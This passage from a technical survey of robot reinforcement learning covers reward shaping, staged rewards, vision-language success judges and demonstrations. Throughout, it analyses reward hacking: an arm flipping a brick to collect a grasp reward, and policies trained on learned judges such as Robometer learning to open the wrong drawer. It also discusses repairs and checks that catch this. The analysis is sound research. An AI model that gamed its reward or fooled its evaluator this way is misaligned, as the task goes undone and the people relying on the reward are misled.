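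$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a) = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

which is exactly the second learner's error. Both therefore make the same adjustments, and the gap between their values stays at $\Phi(s)$. For a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two learners apart by their behaviour. The match is exact when the software keeps a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, one adjustment changes many values at once, so it should hold only approximately.

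The equivalence also suggests how to choose a potential. The ideal $\Phi$ is the return that the best policy would achieve from each state. Nobody knows this return in advance, but a designer can often estimate it. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the learner had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected. A stacking task can be treated the same way, with reaching, grasping and placing as the subgoals instead of flags.

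### What the theorem leaves open

A potential that is highest when the gripper is farthest from the cube still satisfies the theorem, so it leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes that policy much harder to find. In Wiewiora's terms, the robot starts with a bad estimate of the value function and has to correct it through experience, which on a real arm may include collisions.

The policy-invariance theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't make exploration safe. It compares policies by their returns and guarantees nothing about behavior during the thousands of episodes before learning is complete. A potential is also unsuitable for discouraging damage, because the shaping rewards for entering and leaving a state roughly cancel. Suppose a designer lowers the potential by 5 whenever the gripper presses hard on the table. The arm loses about 5 on contact and gets about 5 back when the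 contact ends, so the collision barely changes the episode's total reward. An effective collision penalty must therefore take another form, one that can change which policy is optimal.

Potential-based shaping also preserves errors in the original reward. In the cube task of the first section, slamming the cube down scored 3.5 higher than placing it gently. Both episodes start in the same state, so shaping changes their returns by the same amount, and slamming still scores 3.5 higher.

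### Stacking bricks with staged rewards

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes an early success for shaped rewards in manipulation, although the rewards were not potential-based. A simulated Jaco arm with six joints and three fingers had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to pick up a Duplo brick and press it onto another. The basic reward was 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. Popov and colleagues then added rewards for parts of the task. The table shows the results when every episode began with both bricks on the table.

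| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks only | No success at the task |
| Plus 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 cm | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Plus a reward of up to 0.125 for reaching the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| Plus 0.25 to 0.5 for carrying the brick toward the other one | Learned the whole task |

With the full set of rewards, the arm learned to stack in under 10 million transitions, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Some of this speed came from the learning algorithm, a version of DDPG that Popov and colleagues changed to train its networks many more times for each step of the robot. On the easier task of stacking a brick already in the gripper, the original version made no visible progress in a million steps, while the version with 40 updates per step produced its first successful policies after 200,000.

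They then left the reward alone and changed where the episodes began. A previously trained controller ran the task for a random number of steps, and the learner took over from there. Some episodes began just before the stack was complete, others with the brick in mid-air, and others near the start. From these starts, the arm learned the task in 1 million transitions from the basic reward alone, in all ten training runs. Because this approach adds no rewards, it cannot create a new way to earn them. However, the 1 million transitions do not include the experience that the first controller needed. Popov and colleagues suggest that a human demonstrator could replace that controller on a real robot, but they did not test this. A cruder version, in which some episodes began with the brick in the gripper, was not enough for the basic reward to work.

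Designing the staged rewards took several attempts. In one, the arm learned a grip that was no use for stacking. In another, it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have lost it the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. In a third, it turned the brick over and collected the grasping reward without lifting it, because the software measured the height at the wrong point on the brick.

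DeepMind later opened a blog post, *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), with the example of the turned brick. According to the post, the arm earned reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader asked why the arm had not placed the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised that face even more. Krakovna replied in a comment that the reward was a fixed amount for having the face above 3 cm and did not grow with height. This agrees with the paper, which gives a grasping reward of 0.25 above that threshold. The paper mentions the incident only briefly, as a mistake in designing the reward. The finished policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

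Stacking was probably still the best policy even with the faulty reward. The arm was rewarded at every step, so at the published values a turned brick would yield at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 per episode, while policies that stacked reliably scored above 100. If similar values applied during the design stage, the arm had learned a worse policy that was easy to find. A potential-based bonus would have rewarded turning the brick once instead of at every step, making that behavior less attractive. But the theorem concerns only the best policy, and learning can still stall before reaching it.

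### Distance rewards that taught an arm to do nothing

The hindsight experience replay paper from the same year contains a less happy experiment. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success reward in their pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks with rewards of the form

$$r = \lambda\,\lVert g - s_{\text{object}}\rVert^p - \lVert g - s'_{\text{object}}\rVert^p,$$

where $\lambda$ is 0 or 1 and $p$ sets the power of the distance. With $\lambda = 0$ the robot loses reward according to the distance that remains, and with $\lambda = 1$ it earns the reduction in distance during the step. As the previous section mentioned, these rewards failed on all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones or rewarding the gripper for approaching the object did not help either.

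They offer two explanations. The first is that the reward doesn't match the success test. A box that ends up 8 cm from its target scores almost as well as one at 7 cm, but in the pushing task only the second counts as a success. The second is that a distance reward penalises clumsy first attempts. Suppose the box is 10 cm from its target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction. The average squared distance afterwards is $10^2 + 5^2 = 125$, compared with 100 if the arm had left the box alone. On average, touching the box lowers the reward until the arm can control where the box goes. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

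This experiment is weak evidence against potential-based shaping. With $\lambda = 1$ the reward closely resembles a potential-based bonus, but it lacks the factor $\gamma$ and replaced the success reward instead of adding to it. A potential-based bonus with no task reward would make all policies equally good. Without $\gamma$, the return in an episode that never ends equals the starting distance minus 0.02 times the discounted sum of the later distances (each raised to the power $p$). This favours the same policies as $\lambda = 0$, but with a signal one fiftieth as strong, so the variants were more alike than they look. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude only that simple shaping without knowledge of the task works badly, and they note that a good shaped reward may be hardly easier to design than the motion itself.

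### Potentials learned from demonstrations

Newer work tries to remove the design effort by learning the potential. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system that needs five demonstrations of a task. Software tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions, and a large language model writes short programs that turn the points' relative motion, rather than the raw images, into a progress score. A numerical search tunes the thresholds and weights in each program, and the language model revises the programs that perform best. A good program identifies the stages of the task and gives scores that rise steadily during a successful demonstration. The search tunes on three of the demonstrations and holds back the other two to check that the program generalises, and the best program becomes the potential.

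Xu and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm and compared it with a plain success reward and with ReWiND-CT, a reward model pretrained on a large robot dataset and trained further on the same task. In all three methods, the policy itself started from demonstrations, 20 for the light bulb task and 5 for the other tasks. The table gives successes in 20 test attempts.

| Task | Training time | Success reward only | ReWiND-CT | FLORA |
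|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| | 60 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| | 60 min | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the first two tasks, the gain over ReWiND-CT is in speed, since ReWiND-CT also reached 20 out of 20 by 40 minutes. The same potential helped when the team moved the box, turned the camera by almost 45 degrees or used a different box. After 30 minutes of new training in each case, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with the potential and in none with the plain success reward.

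The program ranked good and bad attempts better than a neural network trained on the same data, scoring 0.80 against the network's 0.60. The network followed the course of successful demonstrations even more closely than the program, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97, but it had seen only successes, and a score that simply rises with time fits those very well. The demonstrations also need variety. In a simulated lever task with objects in new positions, the ranking score dropped from 0.92 to 0.17 when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the workspace.

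Some of FLORA's difficulties come from shaping the reward with a potential. If a peg jams, the arm has to pull it back before trying again, and a potential that measures progress penalizes every step of the withdrawal. The arm regains the lost reward when it moves forward again, so the best policy is unaffected, but the immediate penalty discourages the recovery. Table assembly has a similar problem because the legs can go on in any order. If all the demonstrations follow one order, the potential will discourage the others.

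Xu and colleagues also object to the cancellation. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same total reward as one that never grasped it. They also found training with ordinary potential-based shaping unstable on two simulated tasks. They therefore add a second potential $\Psi(m)$, where $m$ is the highest level of progress so far in the episode. Dropping the object doesn't lower $m$, so the arm keeps the credit for lifting it. By treating $m$ as part of the state, they prove that this addition also preserves the optimal policies.

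The proof holds for an episode that never ends, but the end-of-episode condition applies to $\Psi$ as well. If the software sets $\Psi$ to zero on the last step, the arm loses the shaping reward it had accumulated, and the two failed attempts have equal totals again. Otherwise, the arm keeps a reward for partial progress and the guarantee no longer holds. Training was more stable with the milestones, and they may help in either case because a critic learns from individual steps as well as totals.

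### Does the guarantee survive learning?

A potential that is learned first and then frozen, like FLORA's, keeps the guarantee however bad it is, because the theorem holds for any function of the state. Errors in the potential can only slow learning, though they can slow it considerably. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a model's scores of camera images as the potential. After adapting the model with one demonstration, they report that success rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 real-world attempts, or roughly an hour. They warn that the model can give falsely high scores in unfamiliar scenes, and add an optional check that discounts a score when two ways of estimating progress disagree. Their shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, but a false score can still draw the robot toward the wrong place while it learns.

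In their method, each progress estimate builds partly on the previous one, so the same scene can have different potentials in different episodes. The guarantee can still hold, because the sum cancels as long as the potential that ends one step also begins the next and the first and last potentials do not depend on what the robot does.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* improves its potential throughout training. It relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee also holds for a potential that changes over time. The condition about matching numbers still applies, however, and a replay buffer can easily violate it. The buffer can mix bonuses from different versions of the potential, which brings back the oscillation problem. Suppose an early version rates state A at 0 and state B at 0.5, and a later version lowers B to 0.1. With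 a discount of 0.98, the buffer may contain a step from A to B with the old bonus of 0.49 and a step back from B to A with the new bonus of −0.1. To a critic that trains on both, going back and forth appears to earn about 0.39 every two steps, or about 10 in total.

Implementers can avoid outdated shaping rewards by storing the states and recomputing both potentials with the current version whenever the algorithm draws a batch. This takes more computing, especially if a large image model produces the potential. The critic also needs time to adjust after each change in the potential, because its correct values change too.

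Xu and colleagues claim that their formulation eliminates reward hacking "by construction", but at most it eliminates hacking of the shaping term. On their real arm, a trained classifier supplied the unshaped success reward, as is often the case outside simulation. If such a classifier accepts a peg that is only resting on the rim of the hole, leaving the peg there is an optimal policy under the original reward, and potential-based shaping keeps it optimal.

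## Can a learned model judge success?

When the task is to put a cube on a block, a simulator can compute a yes-or-no reward from the objects' coordinates. On a real robot, a person or a program has to judge success from camera images after every episode.

People can judge whether each attempt succeeded, as they did for the 600-attempt rounds of shirt folding by Amin and colleagues. But one of the training runs described below uses 5,040 episodes, and a person watching each one for 10 seconds would need 14 hours to label them all. Engineers can also write a rule for each task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that counts coloured pixels in one part of the camera image, and calls such rules fragile. So even a yes-or-no reward on a real robot is a measurement that can be wrong.

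Recent work uses a vision-language model (VLM) to judge success. A VLM is a large pretrained network that takes images and text as input and usually outputs text. A success detector outputs yes or no, while other reward models also score partial progress.

### From a video to a score

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first compared three kinds of learned reward in simulation. They trained a VLM to give a yes-or-no verdict on success, a continuous progress score or a progress score from 1 to 5, and then trained policies on each. Policies trained on either progress score learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true reward. Policies trained on the VLM's yes-or-no verdict did clearly worse, perhaps because a mistaken verdict is wrong by the whole reward, while a mistaken progress score is often wrong by only one level.

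Their RoboReward models therefore take the task description and a video of the whole episode as input and return one score at the end. A score of 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

Training data was the main obstacle. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million robot demonstrations, contains almost nothing but successes, and a model trained only on successes won't learn to give low scores. Lee and colleagues therefore manufactured failures from the successes. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot on the stove", so the video counted as a failure. They note that this is hindsight experience replay in reverse. They also cut successful videos off before the task was finished, and added real failures that human evaluators had scored. When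 they left out the manufactured failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

On 2,831 episodes with human-checked scores, their larger model was off by 0.665 levels on average, the smallest error among 22 models. Its accuracy was uneven, and the error was 1.394 on one dataset from a two-armed robot. An average error also doesn't show which episodes the model gets wrong. A judge could score every episode perfectly except those where the robot handles the wrong object, and give those a 5 instead of a 1. If those made up a tenth of the episodes, its average error would be only 0.4, lower than that of every model in the test.

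Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, has an average error of 0.906 on the same benchmark. The two models rank in the same order on the robot as on the benchmark. Twenty trials per cell are too few to determine the size of the gap between RoboReward and a person, but RoboReward was clearly good enough to learn from.

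A little later, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model of the same name with three outputs. From up to eight frames of an episode, the model estimates the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one does the task better. For a successful demonstration, the correct progress is the fraction of the time that has passed, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. No such label exists for a failed attempt, where the robot may advance, drop the object and start again. The model can still learn from failures through the comparison, because a success should rank above a failure at the same task.

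Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Some training pairs contain a demonstration played partly backwards, and others contain a video of a different task, for which the correct progress is zero. They measured accuracy on a scale from −1 to 1, based on how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

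Robometer also determines when an episode ends. In the published recipe, the reward at each step is −1 plus the predicted progress, until the success probability exceeds 0.6. At that step, the reward is 0 and the episode ends. With this recipe, a pretrained policy on a real arm improved from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% using RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake.

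### How a false positive becomes behaviour

If the judge misses a success, the robot loses that reward but can get it the next time it succeeds. If the judge accepts a failure, the reward trains the policy to repeat it. A false positive that occurs in 1% of a random policy's episodes can therefore occur in most of a trained policy's episodes. Accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a poor measure of this risk, because the policy later produces videos that didn't exist when the test was assembled.

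Gumbsch and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a simulated task in which an arm fits a nut onto a peg. They trained a policy using only the yes-or-no answers of an unmodified VLM, which often classified the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the policy never completed the task. On a real robot without a separate check for success, the rising reward would have looked like progress.

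In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compare perceived success, the highest progress that the judge reports, with true success to separate reward hacking from another failure of learned rewards. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has hacked the reward. If both are low, the judge correctly reports that the robot is failing but doesn't give it enough information to improve. They call this second case signal-limited. An extreme example is a judge that always outputs "no", which gives the robot no more to learn from than a sparse reward does before the first success.

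SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning at each query. It describes what has changed since the previous query, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Schroeder and colleagues used it as the only reward on 40 tasks, with policies that started from random actions and had no demonstrations. The policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini 3 Pro was.

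The failures also differed in kind. The team reviewed 100 recorded attempts by hand and sorted the judges' errors.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Took closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |

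The general-purpose models sometimes mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for a lifted one, and the policies learned to produce that view. SOLE-R1 more often gave low scores when the view was unclear. This protects against reward hacking, but it also withholds reward from a robot that has just managed its first grasp.

How a judge errs seems to depend on its training data. Schroeder and colleagues found that reward hacking increased substantially when they left out realistic failed attempts and trained only on expert videos, some partly reversed. Removing the written reasoning made the reward flatter and noisier, and more failures came from an inadequate reward signal.

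In the same experiments, Robometer and RoboReward achieved almost nothing outside one of the simulated benchmarks, although both had worked on real arms. The likely reason is that Liang et al. and Lee et al. started with policies that could already move objects and sometimes succeeded, while a random policy mostly produces flailing unlike anything in the reward models' training data. A reward model that works with one policy may therefore fail with another on the same task.

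### The wrong drawer

Comparing perceived with true success catches a policy that never does the task. *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint, describes a failure that is harder to notice because true success also rises. Luo, Xu and colleagues (not the HIL-SERL team, despite the shared surnames) trained policies on learned rewards and used the simulator's records to see what the policies did.

In the main task, an arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the arm pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes, had a wrong-object failure in 14.1% and failed in other ways in the rest.

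They then trained this policy with Robometer's final success probability as the reward, in five runs of 5,040 episodes each. As a control, they did five more runs with the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points, including those for two other learned rewards with three runs each.

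| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A team that watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with any of these runs. Training with the true reward served as a control, because training itself could have made the arm pull harder at everything. It had little or no such effect, since wrong-object failures stayed roughly unchanged under the true reward. Robometer and the true reward differed by 9.2 points (±3.8), and three more runs of each gave a similar result.

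Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer nearly tripled the rate at which the real arm opened the wrong drawer. The gap between the two trained policies was 14.2 points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 25. The evidence that Robometer increased success on the hardware is weaker, because the range for that gain includes zero. All of the training took place in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the real arm learned from Robometer directly.

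Standard accuracy figures did not reveal that Robometer could barely tell successes from wrong-object failures. A common measure for a judge is the AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 across all failures but 0.539 when only wrong-object failures were compared with successes.

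Both numbers are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were of other kinds, mostly attempts that got nowhere. Robometer told successes from the other failures with an AUROC of .914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

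Easy failures account for most of the average score, so a learned model can score highly by recognising obvious cases, such as a robot arm that moves through the air without opening the drawer.

Luo and colleagues traced the error to the instruction. When they gave Robometer the same videos with "pick up the cup" as the task, its scores fell almost to zero, so the scores do depend on the kind of task. When they asked for the top drawer, however, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the arm had opened the middle one. Its training data included videos with the wrong instruction, but those came from different tasks. The data apparently needed more examples of the same action on the wrong object.

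### Why success and failure grow together

In these drawer episodes, Robometer's mean score was slightly higher for successes (.64) than for wrong-object failures (.61). Training increased both, and an idealised account of training helps explain why.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces episode $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be the judge's score. Training looks for a new distribution $\pi$ with higher scores that does not stray too far from the old one:

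$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. A small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. Now define a candidate solution in which the probability of each episode is multiplied by the exponential of its score:

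$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the old one with every episode reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

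Suppose, with invented scores, that the judge gives 0.8 to every success, 0.8 to every wrong-object failure and 0.2 to everything else. The starting shares are those of the drawer task. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$ and $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so

$$0.172 \times 2.23 \approx 0.383, \qquad 0.141 \times 2.23 \approx 0.314, \qquad 0.687 \times 1.22 \approx 0.839.$$

These add up to about 1.536, and dividing each by that total gives 24.9% successes, 20.4% wrong-object failures and 54.6% others. Both high-scoring outcomes have become more common. The table continues the example with stronger optimisation and adds a judge that gives successes a score of only 0.7.

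| $\beta$ | Equal scores: success / wrong object / other | Success scored 0.7: success / wrong object / other |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.2 / 14.1 / 68.7 | 17.2 / 14.1 / 68.7 |
| 1 | 24.9 / 20.4 / 54.6 | 23.1 / 20.9 / 56.0 |
| 0.2 | 49.5 / 40.6 / 9.9 | 37.3 / 50.4 / 12.2 |
| 0.05 | 55.0 / 45.0 / 0.0 | 14.2 / 85.8 / 0.0 |

If the judge gives successes and wrong-drawer failures equal scores, training never changes the ratio between them. It only removes the aimless episodes, so the robot ends up opening the wrong drawer almost half the time. If the judge scores the wrong drawer slightly higher, the success rate first rises and then falls below its starting value, but a team that stopped training early would see only the rise.

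Under weak optimisation, an outcome's share grows if its average score is above the average over all episodes, which is 0.39 in the example, even if successes score higher still. On the real drawer data, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all episodes averaged 0.32, so the share of these failures would grow.

The starting share of wrong-object failures also matters. If the judge scores success and wrong-object failures equally, a policy that begins with 80% success and 1% wrong-object failures can end with at most 1.2% wrong-object failures. The effect was easy to see in the drawer policy because that policy was weak and often confused the drawers. But even a good policy can get worse if the judge scores the wrong object higher. With the scores in the last column and $\beta = 0.05$, the 1% grows to about 8.5%.

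Real training differs from this idealisation. The algorithm in the drawer experiments limits the size of each update but does not penalise the total distance from the starting policy, and it can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting episodes by their Robometer scores, choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For a different reward, a small classifier trained on labelled episodes, the calculation predicted a 33-point increase in success, but the measured increase was 16. The calculation is useful for predicting the direction of a change, but its estimates of the size are poor.

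The fit was closer in a more restricted set-up, where the policy stayed frozen and training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns that set the robot's motion. Predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89 over 26 settings. Some of those runs also went past the peak in the table. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4.

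### Cubes in different places

For a second task, Luo and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training. The arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so it tends to stack the other one if the cubes are swapped. Because the policy may stack the decoy instead of the red cube, comparing the decoy's score with the average of all episodes would be misleading.

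Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. The prediction was that, with a decoy of nearly the same red as the target, wrong-object stacks would become more common if the decoy was in the favoured position, but not if the target was. In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the favoured position but was blue in half of the episodes. Robometer could distinguish blue from red and, averaged over both decoys, gave higher scores to stacks from the target's position.

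| Arrangement | Wrong-object stacks before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, near-red or blue | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. Training on the true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in every arrangement. Training with Robometer also eliminated them in the second and third arrangements, where success reached 88% and 84%. Robometer produced a good policy or a very bad one depending on which cube was in which position, so a team that tested only one arrangement could have concluded that it was either good or bad.

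### Repairs, and what each one assumes

A stricter threshold, the most obvious repair, works only if real successes get the highest scores. In episodes from the restricted drawer experiments, Robometer's success test at 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, so they incurred less of the per-step penalty. The recipe still favored the wrong drawer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. In a second drawer study, which started from a policy with earlier training on learned rewards, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring episodes out of 20,992 were wrong-object failures, so a strict enough threshold would have rejected nearly every success while still accepting those failures.

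A more careful instruction can also make the judge stricter. In Demo2Reward, the method of Gumbsch and colleagues, a second VLM rewrites the task instruction until the judge classifies a few demonstrations correctly, usually 3 to 10. Each demonstration supplies many examples, because every version cut off before the task is finished should get a "no". An instruction's score is the share of correct "no" answers plus 0.01 times the share of correct "yes" answers. The small weight shows that they worry far more about false positives than about missed successes. It also means that an instruction scores 1.00 if the judge always answers "no", but 0.99 if the judge accepts every success and 2% of unfinished attempts. They therefore repeat the search from different starting points and keep the best result.

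They report that the method produced better policies than other VLM rewards on several simulated tasks, and that a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot. The method suits their nut example well, where the judge output "yes" too soon. But the negative examples all come from demonstrations of the right task, so they include unfinished attempts but no completed attempts on the wrong object. The search therefore would not favor an instruction that rules out the wrong drawer.

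Confidence gating gives less weight to a score when the judge's confidence is low. RARM, a 2026 method that Luo and colleagues mention, compares progress with a reference and gates it this way. Robo-Dopamine similarly discounts estimates that conflict. Gating relies on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, which is plausible for an unfamiliar scene or a hidden object. In the drawer task, however, RoboReward gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a second judge would not obviously help either, because Robometer and RoboReward, which both started from versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL, make the same mistake.

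Another approach is to predict what a successful attempt would look like and reward the robot for matching it. A robot that hovers near the handle then receives little reward, because the drawer moves in the prediction but not in reality. But if the model that generates the prediction interprets "middle drawer" as loosely as Robometer does, the prediction may show the wrong drawer, and the robot would be rewarded for opening it. A strict comparison would also penalise a good solution that differs from the predicted one.

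Luo and colleagues propose changing the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated episode, the software puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place and renders the frames again for Robometer. If the arm opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that never moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the score for successes stayed about the same. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost exactly as the true reward did. In the bad stacking arrangement, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero. On the real Franka arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

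Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved by more than 1 mm, ruined training on the drawer task. The starting policy had moved another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes.

Re-rendering needs a simulator that can restore each moment of the episode and a list of the objects that the instruction names. It also assumes that the task never requires moving other objects, which is false if the robot has to clear something out of the way first. Re-rendering can hide unsafe behavior from the judge. If the arm sweeps a glass off the table on the way to the drawer, the judge receives images in which the glass is back in place.

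A team can also test the reward model before training. Following the reweighting argument, the team runs the starting policy, labels each episode by outcome, scores all the episodes with the reward model, and compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If the failures score higher, training should make them more common. The check takes 120 to 512 episodes, few enough for a person to label from video on a real robot, while one training run takes 5,040. Luo and colleagues tried the check in nine studies. The result agreed with what happened in all nine, and in seven they had made the prediction beforehand.

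Choosing what to compare against requires some knowledge of the policy. In the harmless stacking arrangement with the near-red decoy, wrong-object stacks scored .52 on average and all episodes .34, so the drawer version of the check would have raised a false alarm. Comparing wrong-object stacks with target stacks, which scored .73, gave the right answer. The check also works only if the starting policy already makes the mistake, since a failure that appears only during training provides no episodes to score beforehand.

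People can also label only the outcomes they have thought of. Even the true reward in the drawer experiments measured only the middle drawer. Under that reward, the share of episodes in which the arm opened both the middle drawer and a wrong one rose by 3.7 points, and all of these episodes counted as successes.

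## What do demonstrations and human corrections add?

A demonstration puts a success into the replay buffer before the robot has achieved one itself. In the invented cube example, an untrained arm needed about 100,000 episodes to reach its first reward by chance. A person steering the same arm could record 20 successes in a few minutes.

The simplest way to use those recordings is behaviour cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. It needs no reward, because a network learns to output the action that the person took in each recorded situation. This avoids the early phase of random motion, but small errors add up. As Amin and colleagues explain in a blog post about their π*0.6 model, each mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a bigger mistake is more likely. The demonstrations seldom show how to recover, because the person rarely needed to. If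 a cloned policy makes an error it cannot recover from in one decision out of 1,000, it completes a 500-decision task only $0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$ of the time.

Reinforcement learning and human corrections, in which a person takes over during an attempt, both add data from the situations that the policy itself leads to. Methods that combine these with demonstrations differ mainly in how closely the robot must imitate the person.

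### How closely to follow the demonstrations

The least restrictive approach keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer and otherwise trains as usual. DDPGfD ("DDPG from demonstrations") does this with the actor-critic method described in the first section. RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), on which HIL-SERL builds, also draws half of every training batch from the prior data. If that data consists of 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, one transition in 100 carries the reward, and nearly half of all batches with 64 such samples contain one. By comparison, a single success in a buffer of a million transitions appeared in one batch out of 7,800. But neither method limits what the robot may try, so early exploration can still be erratic, and the critic can overestimate the value of actions that are not in the demonstrations.

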